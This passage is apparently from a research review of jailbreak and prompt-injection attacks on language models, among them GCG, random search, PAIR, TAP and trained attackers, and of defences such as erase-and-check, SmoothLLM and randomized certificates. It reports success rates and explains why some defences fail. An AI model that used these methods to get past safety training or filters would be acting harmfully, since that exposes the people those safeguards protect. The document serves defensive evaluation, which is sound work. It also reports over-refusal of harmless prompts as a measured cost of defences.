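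### A random search that beat GCG

Boreiko and colleagues found that a random search far outperformed a gradient attack. They tested ten open models with GCG, which uses gradients, and PRS, a random search that needs only token probabilities. GCG succeeded on 28% of requests on average and PRS on 89%. When the researchers adapted both attacks to the bigram filter, the averages fell to 24% and 82%. The table gives some of the results without the filter, along with those of PAIR, which rewrites the request and needs only the model's text output.

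| Model | GCG | PRS | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 82% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 95% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 97% | 4% |
| Gemma 7B | 14% | 46% | 9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70% | 98% | 19% |
| Average of all ten | 28% | 89% | 13% |

PRS puts the request inside a long hand-written template, while GCG adds a suffix to the bare request. The template may account for most of the gap between them, so the result doesn't show that random choices are better than gradients. Running GCG inside the same template would show how much of the gap is due to the template. The attacks also used different amounts of computation, because each followed its own stopping rule.

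Which model looks safer also depends on the search used. GCG's success rate falls from 36% on Llama 2 7B to 10% on Llama 3.1 8B, but PRS's rises from 82% to 97%. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model against attacks, which made it more robust to gibberish. A developer who tested only with GCG would think the newer model was much safer.

### Removing the gradient from the search

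*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) comes close to isolating the effect of the gradient by comparing GCG with a method called RAILS. At each step, RAILS makes about a thousand copies of the suffix, changes tokens at random, runs the model on every copy and keeps the one with the lowest loss. GCG differs mainly in using the gradient to shortlist tokens. Both methods had 250,000 trials, a 20-token suffix and one submitted query. The basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests against Llama-2-7B and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

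Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran an even closer comparison by keeping GCG's code and settings and replacing only the gradient's proposals with random ones. The target, Qwen3-4B, acted as an office assistant that reads emails and files containing planted instructions. Random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. Code checked whether the assistant had carried out the planted instruction, so a judge's mistakes could not have affected the result. But the attacks were prompt injections, and random proposals might do worse when the model has a harmful request to refuse.

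Both results fit the earlier four-word example, in which the exact loss corrected a bad ranking. If the gradient's shortlist is unreliable, the attacker loses little by drawing from the whole vocabulary, as long as they then test hundreds of candidates on the model. This testing is essential, since Hofer and colleagues found that random tokens with no search did much worse than GCG, as did Ciosek and colleagues in their jailbreak tests.

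For an attacker who has to submit text, the main benefit of having the weights may therefore be a private copy of the model. Even a random search can run its 250,000 trials on that copy without the provider interfering.

The full version of RAILS succeeded on 80% of requests in the same test, much better than GCG. It saves every suffix it tries and selects 100 at the end, half for their low loss and half from random points in the run. It then generates an answer to each on the private copy and keeps the suffixes whose answers a judge labels harmful. With only one submission, it succeeded 78% of the time. Almost all the improvement seems to come from checking the answers before submitting, which a GCG attacker could do too.

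The paper's main comparison, 90% for RAILS and 44% for GCG on Llama-2-7B, is less fair because RAILS had up to 614,400 trials and 20 submissions per request, and GCG's figure came from earlier work.

### Text-only attacks on defended models

Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, a text-only search that extends PAIR. One language model writes several versions of a prompt, another scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the most promising versions. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time, whether it tuned a prompt to one task or to many. GCG succeeded 23% and 24% of the time in the same two settings.

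TAP's results depended heavily on which model wrote the prompts. When the smaller GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5, the success rate for prompts meant to work on many tasks fell from 45% to 11%, well below GCG's. TAP may therefore improve as language models improve, without any change to the method, though a model with strong safety training may refuse to write the prompts.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* compares GCG with its own text-only attack, in which a model learns from the judge's scores which prompts work. Both attacks could draw 512 answers from the target for each request. These are the results on the 60 requests used for training:

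| Target | GCG | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B with continuous adversarial training | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and a detector | not applicable | 35% |

The last two training methods teach the model to refuse even when something disturbs its internal states or embeddings. GCG and the trained attacker did about equally well against the smaller Qwen model with no added defence. The defences stopped GCG almost completely, but the trained attacker still succeeded on more than half the requests unless a detector was also used. This pattern is a warning sign of gradient masking.

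GCG's objective probably explains part of the difference. GCG is usually optimised to make the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase, while the trained attacker is optimised for a high score from the judge. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, GCG was stronger against circuit breakers when it too was optimised for a judge's score. So the comparison is partly between a generic attack and one that responds to the defence.

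Training had also included these 60 requests against each target, but that doesn't explain the trained attacker's advantage, because on 40 new requests it succeeded 72% of the time against circuit breakers and GCG never succeeded. The same judge was used to train the attacker and to count its successes, so the attacker may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Human labels lowered its success rates, especially against circuit breakers, but it still clearly beat the untrained version of the same attack.

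The researchers tested the GLM-5.3-Flash API, with its undisclosed detector, and allowed 128 attempts per request. The best earlier attack they tried against it succeeded 27.5% of the time. An attacker trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself reached 85%, and one trained only on the open Qwen2.5 32B model reached 92.5%. The percentages fit a sample of 40 requests, which would mean 34 and 37 successes, so the difference between the two could be chance. But training on an open model clearly worked well, even though the attack never used that model's gradients.

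The team first considered OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). An attacker searching on a private copy of a model doesn't risk suspension.

### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with the participants in their public competition on the 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries on each. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, although participants were not told about the defences.

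The human participants together did better than the search partly because of their number, since a scenario counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have helped it significantly. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

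Neither the people nor the search used gradients, but the result matters for white-box testing because a test without skilled human attackers may miss successful attacks.

### Suffixes tried on other models

An attacker without the target's weights can use gradients from a surrogate model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes tuned on small open models also worked on closed models, including GPT-3.5. Many people concluded that such suffixes would work on almost any model.

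Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether suffixes transfer to 13 open models, using three of the original sets of source models. They measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate above the rate for plain requests. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes tuned on either Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B did not work reliably on the other. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

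The models that resisted best had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only on example answers were much easier to break. Some transfer may have gone unnoticed because the judge, an early version of Llama Guard, missed half the harmful answers in a later check. But the judge did register successes on several other models, so its misses can't explain why transfer was so inconsistent.

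Later work also suggests that GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target. Nurlanov and colleagues tuned suffixes on open models and tried up to 20 of them per request on three closed models:

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

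The 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2% in the paper's summary are the best results for each target, but no single set of source models produced all three. The percentages fit a sample of 41 requests, so the rise from 12.2% to 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo would be from five successes to nine, which could be chance. An attacker with one submission would also succeed less often than one with 20.

Hofer and colleagues also tested prompt injection, but on newer models. They took suffixes and prefixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. These strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three much larger Qwen models, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, strings tuned on many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time. These closed models are from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the figures are only a rough guide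 to current systems.

Whether an attack transfers between models depends on the kind of attack. In the tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, a model trained to generate GCG-style suffixes succeeded on at most 23% of the training requests against any target, and on none against the defended models. But the attacker trained against Qwen2.5 32B succeeded on nearly every request against GLM-5.3-Flash. A suffix may depend on details of one model's weights, while a trained attacker can learn more general ways to phrase a request.

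### When a surrogate's gradients help

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what the suffixes that transfer have in common. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models. For each model, they also calculated a refusal direction v by averaging its internal states for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. A suffix's push is

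push = a · v − a' · v,

where a is the model's internal state after the plain request and a' is its state after the request with the suffix. A large push means that the suffix has moved the model away from the state in which it usually refuses.

Suffixes with a large push transferred best, and requests that the model associated less strongly with refusal were easier to break. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one predicted transfer only weakly. Suffixes tuned on Llama 3.2 1B also worked better on the less strongly aligned Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. This may be because a suffix has to push harder to break a well-aligned model, which leaves some margin on a less aligned one. The results of Nurlanov and colleagues show a similar pattern, since Llama 2 was a better source than the easily broken Vicuna for attacks on all three closed models.

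A surrogate's gradients are most useful when the surrogate belongs to the same family as the target and is at least as hard to break. Using several surrogates or shorter suffixes may also help. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than those of 40 to 60, although the longer ones worked better on the source model.

Private safety training can make even a very close surrogate useless. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on top of an existing model. Suffixes tuned on either the original or the adapted model almost never worked on the other. But *Snare* is designed specifically against suffix searches, so the private training in an ordinary company product would probably have much less effect.

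### Refusal at the start of an answer

Suffix attacks work as well as they do partly because safety alignment is shallow. As Qi and colleagues found, refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of the answer. For an answer that begins with a compliant opening, the probabilities multiply:

p(harmful answer) = p(opening) × p(harmful continuation, given the opening).

Suppose an unaligned model gives a compliant opening 40% of the time and follows it with harmful content 90% of the time, so 36% of its answers are harmful. Safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 0.1% but doesn't change how often harmful content follows one. Only 0.09% of answers are now harmful, and the model looks very safe. If a suffix then raises the chance of a compliant opening to 50%, 45% of answers are harmful. If training had also cut the chance of harmful content after a compliant opening to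 10%, the same suffix would produce harmful answers only 5% of the time.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this weakness to models learning one token at a time. The training gradients are concentrated at the start of the answer, so the model learns less about what to do later. This makes sense for refusals, because once an answer has begun with an apology, the rest is easy to predict, so its loss is small and the weights change little. A training set of ordinary refusals also contains no answers that start to comply and then stop.

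PRS succeeded on 46% of requests against Gemma 7B and on at least 82% against every other model. This may be because Gemma tended to refuse right after the forced opening. It did so only with the safety system prompt, so its training alone was not enough to produce these refusals.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports mixed results for deeper alignment, which trains models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. It made Llama 2 more robust, but the model also refused more legitimate requests. On Gemma 2, it hardly helped against attacks that reword the request. AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from human-written jailbreaks, succeeded 94% of the time against the deeply aligned version and 92% against the ordinary one.

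The paper's own method checks the model's internal states every 25 tokens during generation and stops the answer if they indicate harm. This cut the attack success rate on Gemma 2 9B from over 50% to 2% across four standard attacks. The internal states evidently contained a usable sign of harm that the model's text did not. But the check is a form of activation detector, so a convincing test would also need an attacker who optimises against it.

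### Strange suffixes and persuasive prose

Deeper alignment may do little against AutoDAN because a persuasive prompt doesn't need to force the opening words of the model's response. A suffix leaves the harmful request undisguised and is meant to stop the model from refusing it. Presenting the same request as part of a novel or a safety exercise can make it look legitimate, so the model may not refuse either at the start of its response or later.

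A defence that works against one kind of prompt can fail completely against the other. Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected essentially all unadapted GCG suffixes but left PAIR's average success rate unchanged at 13%. Circuit breakers resisted GCG with a fixed opening but not Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker, which writes ordinary prose.

A developer who tests only with rewritten requests can also overestimate a model's robustness. PAIR, which rewrites requests, succeeded on only 4% of them against Llama 2 7B, but GCG succeeded on 36% and PRS on 82%. Only six of the 34 attacks listed in the survey by Xu and colleagues need white-box access, so a test that takes its attacks from the literature could easily include many kinds of rewriting and no gradient search.

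## Guarantees that hold for every attacker within stated limits

Even thousands of failed attacks give only a statistical limit on the success rate of attacks of the same kind. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no prompt in a defined set gets past the defence. Within that set, the attacker's gradients and computing power don't matter, because the proof covers every prompt a search could find. The value of a certificate depends on which prompts the set contains and what the proof assumes.

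### Checking every shortened prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence that uses a filter to label text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system blocks the prompt.

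To prove this, let x be a harmful request that the filter flags on its own, and let s be any suffix of m tokens, where m is at most d. Removing the last m tokens of x + s leaves x, which the filter flags, so the system blocks x + s.

The argument doesn't depend on the content of s, so measuring the certified rate doesn't require running an attack. The rate equals the share of unmodified harmful requests that the filter flags. Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held out from training. Without erase-and-check, 20-token suffixes made with GCG got every harmful prompt past the same DistilBERT filter.

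The proof is exact for each request, but the rate is an estimate from a sample. With 120 requests and no misses, the filter could still miss up to 2.5% of similar requests. It might miss more requests of other kinds, since the training and test requests came from the same collection.

The proof is also about tokens, but a real attacker submits text. If the first letters of the suffix merge with the last word of the request into a single token, removing whole tokens never leaves exactly x. A careful implementation would need to handle this case, for example by removing characters instead of tokens.

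### The price in blocked messages

With d = 20, the filter makes 21 checks on each prompt. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes were independent, the system would block

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

of harmless prompts. The mistakes aren't independent, because neighbouring versions of a prompt differ by one token and the filter usually gives them the same verdict. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, so that it would not mistake an unfinished question for a harmful one. In their tests the system passed at least 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. However, these prompts averaged about 15 tokens, so many ran out of tokens before the twentieth removal. Longer messages would give the filter more chances to make a mistake.

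Better training can't remove all the wrongful refusals. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" begins with the harmful request "How do I build a bomb", so a filter that correctly flags the beginning will block the whole question. The guarantee requires this because it covers every continuation of a harmful request, including the ones that make it harmless.

An attacker can also put the extra tokens elsewhere in the prompt. To cover one block of up to d tokens at any position, the system has to remove each possible block in turn, which takes roughly 2,000 checks for a 100-token prompt with d = 20. Covering six tokens scattered through the same prompt would take more than a billion checks. With DistilBERT and short prompts, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

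### A vote over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) derives a different kind of guarantee for a defence that votes over N randomly altered copies of a prompt. A judge labels the answer to each copy, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

The guarantee assumes that the attack fails on a copy exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Robey and colleagues call such a suffix k-unstable. Let α be the probability that one copy defeats the attack. Under the assumption, α is the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix and actually replace a character with a different one. The whole defence then succeeds with probability

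Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N,

with N/2 rounded up if necessary. This is the binomial probability that at least half the copies defeat the attack.

The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If stopping the attack takes k = 8 changed characters in the suffix, the attack fails on each altered copy about 78% of the time, and a vote over ten copies stops it about 99% of the time. Changing only 5% alters eight characters, and all eight would have to fall in the suffix. That happens less than 1% of the time, so the vote would almost never stop the attack. The guarantee is therefore very sensitive to k, which the defender doesn't control.

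SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than erase-and-check's because it depends on an assumption about the suffix, which the attacker chooses. An attacker who averages the loss over random draws is searching for a suffix that violates this assumption. Erase-and-check assumes only that the filter flags the plain request, which the defender can check before any attack.

### What attacks show about the assumption

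Even suffixes that nobody designed to survive random changes don't fit the assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed different numbers of characters in GCG suffixes and measured how often the attack still worked on Llama 2. The success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero at some k. For scattered changes, they fitted the curve

ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

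According to this curve, the attack would still work about 1.3% of the time no matter how many characters changed. When the changes were consecutive, the minimum success rate was 4.3%.

Attacks fitted to the defence have given mixed results. Robey and colleagues attacked a simplified version of SmoothLLM that has usable gradients, and the resulting suffixes did no better against the real defence than ordinary ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, searched for suffixes without gradients by testing them on the complete defended system. Their 20-token suffixes stopped models from refusing 32% to 38% of 50 requests, depending on the model. The same attack succeeded on every request against most of the defences that make no random changes. Chen and colleagues think that randomness mainly obstructed the search and that better suffixes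 exist. Their judge only looked for refusal phrases, so some successes may have been harmless answers.

Rewritten requests challenge the assumption more clearly, because they have no fragile suffix and a model can usually understand a persuasive paragraph with a few typos. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that PAIR succeeded against Vicuna with SmoothLLM 52% of the time using prompts made for the undefended model, and 60% when they ran it against the defended model.

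### Certificates that still depend on the attack

Kumarappan and Mehrotra weaken SmoothLLM's assumption by allowing a suffix to still work on up to a share ε of the copies in which at least k of its characters have changed. In their example, a company accepts ε = 5%, and the fitted curve gives k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the characters makes the attack fail on each copy at least 93% of the time. With ten copies, the whole defence easily meets the company's 95% target.

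The figure is more realistic, but it doesn't cover every suffix of that length, because ε and k come from measurements on existing GCG suffixes. The threat model also excludes an attacker who adapts to the random changes. An attacker with gradients could look for a suffix with a higher ε.

Lin and colleagues add a step that repairs each altered copy, for instance by paraphrasing it, before the model answers. Their guarantee says that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε (here ε is the chance that the whole defence fails) if each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

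1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

With ten copies and a target of 95%, each copy must lead to a refusal at least 89% of the time. The exact binomial formula requires only about 70%, so the bound is far from tight at this size, although the paper calls it tight. A larger problem is that the proof doesn't show that copies of an unknown attack will reach either figure. The paper gives no certified rate, and PAIR succeeded on 22% of requests when it targeted the Vicuna model protected by the "guaranteed" defence.

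### Certificates that do not depend on the attack

Chen and colleagues certify a harm detector without assuming anything about how the attacker chose the tokens. In one version, the system hides each token with probability β and runs the detector on what remains. Let g(x) be the probability that the detector flags a randomly masked copy of x. If the attacker changes d tokens to make x', the masks hide all d of them with probability βᵈ, and the masked copies of x and x' are then identical. In the worst case, the detector passes every other copy. Therefore

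g(x') ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ).

If the detector flags every copy of x, the bound is βᵈ, which shrinks quickly as d grows. The system can use such a small bound only if it blocks a prompt even when very few copies are flagged. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 46 flagged copies in a million. With β = 0.25, changing seven tokens leaves at least 61 flagged copies in a million and changing eight leaves only 15, so this method could certify at most seven changes. In a test where the attacker could change anything after the first ten tokens, it certified an average of 6.57 changes.

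When the attacker could change any token, the certificate for a GPT-4o detector covered an average of about two changes. A much larger guarantee would add little, because the researchers estimated that changing about three tokens removes the harmful meaning from a typical request. When they applied SmoothLLM's random character changes before running a Llama 3 detector, the certificate covered an average of 5.26 changed characters after a fixed opening. The GCG suffixes in the SmoothLLM experiments were much longer, averaging 95 characters.

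The low threshold is a serious practical weakness because a service would have to run the detector tens of thousands of times on each message to notice scores near it. Raising the threshold to 10% reduced the certified number of tokens to zero in the configurations the researchers checked.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, describe a system that shows the model several copies of the user's prompt, each keeping a random 70% of the tokens, and takes a majority vote. They report that the system provably refuses 73.5% of harmful requests even when an attacker with access to the weights changes up to five tokens.

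This can't be right, because if each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, and in the worst case it changes the verdict on all of them, which is a majority. The paper's proof leads to the same conclusion. It requires the correct verdict to lead the other by more than 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that a copy hides every changed token. The theorem gives this threshold as 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by exactly 1. For one changed token ρ is 0.3, so the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4, and it certifies nothing at this setting because no lead can be larger than 1.

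A majority vote can work only if most copies hide all the changed tokens. If each copy kept 10% of the tokens, it would hide all five changed tokens slightly more than half the time. But the model scored 34% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when it saw only 10% of the tokens, compared with 68% when it saw 70%.

| Certificate | Permitted inputs | Assumption | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
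| Kumar and colleagues | Plain request plus up to d tokens at the end | The filter flags the plain request | 92% of requests (Llama 2), 100% (DistilBERT) |
| Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Request plus a suffix like those measured | At most 5% of copies with six or more changed suffix characters still work | At least a 95% chance of stopping the attack, in one example |
| Lin and colleagues | Any prompt that meets the assumption | Enough of the altered copies lead to refusals | No rate given |
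| Chen and colleagues | Request with a few tokens replaced | None about the attack; 99% confidence in the detector's measured score | About 2 tokens anywhere, or 6 to 7 after a fixed opening, on average |
| Cheng and colleagues | Request with up to five tokens changed | None about the attack | 73.5% reported; the proof supports 0% |

### When the attacker rewrites the request

Rando and colleagues object to limits on jailbreak attackers, and their objection also applies to these certificates, since real attackers needn't stay inside the permitted set. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. Lin and colleagues tested attacks outside the set by creating prompts against undefended Vicuna and then trying them on the defended versions. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that learns and combines persuasive strategies. The last column gives the model's accuracy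 on ordinary instructions.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% | 80% | 38% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 38% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 52% | 52% | 20% |

Erase-and-check stopped every GCG prompt but let through more than a third of AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts, even though those were not designed to evade it. A certified rate of 92% or 100% for suffixes is therefore not a rate for jailbreaks in general.

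A narrow guarantee is still useful because it rules out one kind of attack, even when the attacker adapts to the defence. In the table, the perplexity filter stops GCG just as well as erase-and-check and barely reduces usefulness. But Chen and colleagues adapted their suffix search to a perplexity filter and then succeeded on 99% of requests against Llama 3 8B. No such search can beat erase-and-check if its filter flags the plain request and the suffix stays within d tokens. The attacker then has to find an alternative to gradient search for a suffix, which is among the easiest methods to automate.

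Schwinn and colleagues beat erase-and-check by making the request vague. This doesn't contradict the proof, which protects every wording that the filter flags but no others. If the developer trains the filter to recognise another wording, the guarantee immediately covers that wording with any short suffix too.

It is less clear whether the guarantee is worth its drawbacks. Erase-and-check halved Vicuna's accuracy on ordinary instructions, which few providers would accept for protection against one kind of attack. It is easier to justify for a service with short messages and a narrow purpose, because the filter needs fewer checks and its developer can train it on the questions customers ask.

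## Reading the claims of published defences

A paper can describe a much stronger attacker than the one its researchers tested, and readers may not be able to tell this from the number in the abstract. Before relying on a published defence, they need to check the attacker described, the attacks the researchers ran and the number reported. Five papers from 2026 show what to look for.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) inserts punctuation into every prompt to break up the wording that jailbreaks rely on. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model break a request into parts, rebuild it and check whether anything is missing. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that reads the model's internal states. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained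 State Space Models* presents the state-space detector mentioned earlier, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests combinations of existing filters and safety prompts.

| Defence | Attacker described | Attacks run | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlcaTRAz | Three levels, up to an attacker who knows the exact rule | 22 published attacks, fixed in advance | Best combined score in 73.4% of model-attack pairs |
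| CASCADE's most secure combination | Text-only access, one message | Five published attacks, with 5 to 80 tries per request | Success rates 97.4% lower on average |
| DoubtProbe | Text-only access to the defended system | Nine sets of fixed prompts; three text-only searches | Average success rate down from 23.7% to 3.3% |
| MTK | White-box access to the model and detector | GCG with three different evasion terms | Joint success and evasion rate of 17% on Llama-2-7B and 13% on Vicuna-7B |
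| State-space detector | Fixed attacks, then score access and white-box access | Fixed templates; changes to embeddings; token replacements | Every fixed attack detected |

### AlcaTRAz and the attacker who knows the rule

Reš and colleagues found their punctuation rule with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines the best of many candidates. They describe an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows that something alters the prompt, and one who knows the exact rule and can search against it. Because they ran only fixed attacks, they say their results measure robustness against the unaware attacker, and they claim no robustness against the attacker who knows the rule.

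The 73.4% is the share of 726 model-attack pairs in which AlcaTRAz had the best combined score among four defences, not the share of attacks it blocked. This score adds the drop in average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 10, to the change in the quality of answers to harmless questions. A defence can therefore have the best score for a pair even if that score is low, as long as the other three score lower.

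The separate figures are more informative. Among answers to attacks, the share scoring 8 to 10 for compliance fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, while the average score on short, harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. The same judge guided the search for the rule and scored the final test, so part of the improvement may come from quirks in that judge's scoring. At most, the results show that the rule roughly halves the share of highly compliant answers when attackers don't know about it, with little effect on short factual questions.

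An attacker who knew the rule would probably do much better. The rule makes no random choices and picks positions based on the prompt's length, so if the suffix stays the same length, the added characters stay in the same places and GCG can treat them as fixed text. There is some sign of this weakness in the results for the fixed attacks, where prompts from a random search, made without the rule in place, still had a median score of 8 with the defence on.

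### CASCADE's case for black-box advice

*CASCADE* favours text-only, single-message tests because attacks that succeed in them also work for attackers with more access. The paper uses this argument to recommend defences, but a defence that stops an attacker with little access may fail against one with more.

The text-only assumption is also doubtful for the filters. The most secure combination checks the prompt with Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, adds a safety reminder, and checks the answer with Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. Anyone can download all five filters, so an attacker with only ordinary access to the main model may still have gradients for the filters. The agents in *Claudini* found searches that got up to 80% of new requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B alone. Getting one prompt past the whole combination would be harder, but *CASCADE* did not test an attacker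 who tried to do this.

Two of the five attacks in *CASCADE* used ready-made suffixes. Some of these suffixes came from a gradient search on Vicuna, one of the two models used to measure the 97.4%, but that search did not include the filters. *CASCADE* also chose its attacks by their success on undefended models and acknowledges that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence.

The black-box setting is still useful for a company choosing among filters. Many attackers probably reuse published prompts, and a comparison on equal terms shows which filters add protection and what their drawbacks are. The test was stricter than a single submission in one respect, since a request counted as broken if any of up to 80 tries worked. On two newer models, the most secure combination reduced attack success rates by 96.3% and 100%, but it also rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts designed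 to look suspicious. The undefended models rejected none of these prompts.

The setting is less useful for the strongest closed models. In *CASCADE*'s pilot runs, the attacks almost never worked on these models even without added defences, so testing with these attacks could not have shown which defence helped.

The 97.4% figure is an average of relative reductions. Suppose one attack's success rate falls from 90% to 9% and another's falls from 10% to zero. The average reduction is 95%, but an attacker who chooses the first attack still succeeds on 9% of requests. A company can conclude that the combination stopped nearly all attempts by five known attacks on two older models, but not that it would stop 97.4% of jailbreaks.

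### DoubtProbe's average and its worst case

DoubtProbe blocks a request if the rebuilt version has lost important content or if a separate check of the original finds harmful intent.

The headline figure of 3.3% is an unweighted average over nine sets of fixed prompts. Six of the nine rates are zero, but role-play prompts known as DAN still succeeded 24.9% of the time. Some of the zeros are also less impressive than they look, because the ready-made GCG prompts worked on only 7% of requests even without the defence.

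The abstract gives a success rate of 10.0% for prompts from the JailbreakBench collection, but no JailbreakBench set exceeds 4.9% in the detailed results. The 10.0% probably includes the DAN prompts, which came from another collection.

Yin and colleagues also ran three searches directly against the defended system, with 100 harmful requests each. LLM-Fuzzer succeeded on 4%, PAIR on 10% and a version of AutoDAN on 22%. Ready-made PAIR prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time. AutoDAN's 22%, with an interval of 15% to 31%, is a better summary of the defence than the 3.3%. An attacker who ran all three searches would break between 22% and 36% of the requests, depending on how much their successes overlap.

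These searches make the evidence stronger than AlcaTRAz's, but the attackers tested were still text-only. DoubtProbe runs on Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone can download, and the paper prints the instructions the defence gives the model. An attacker could therefore run a private copy of the whole defence and compute gradients through much of it. The strongest conclusion the evidence supports is that text-only searches can still get past the defence on about a fifth of requests. The success rate of a gradient search is unknown.

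### When the rival defences seem broken

AlcaTRAz and DoubtProbe both compare well with Llama Guard, but the comparison may be unfair. Reš and colleagues found that answers to harmless questions averaged 1.10 out of 10 with Llama Guard in place. Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 led to 83% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test of helpfulness, being refused. But in *CASCADE*, adding Llama Guard 3 as an output filter reduced performance on AlpacaEval by only 4.1%.

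These results are hard to reconcile unless the teams set up the filter very differently. Yin and colleagues' version also let through harmful answers to 36% of one set of attack prompts, which is odd for a filter that blocks most harmless requests. Reš and colleagues warn that their result may depend on thresholds and implementation.

The same problem affects SmoothLLM, which refused 95% of the AlpacaEval instructions in the DoubtProbe test. Readers should check how a rival defence performs on harmless requests before giving much weight to a claim that a new defence beats it.

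### MTK and the product of two rates

MTK compares a new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it ranks all 1,600 by how close the internal state they produce is to the one the new prompt produces, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. A second program, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of these averages.

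Zhang and colleagues give the attacker full access to the model and detector. They calculate the chance that an attack both produces a harmful answer and escapes detection as

ASR × (1 − TPR),

where ASR ignores the detector and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of attack prompts that the detector flags. This formula is correct only if the detector misses successful jailbreaks as often as it misses attack prompts in general.

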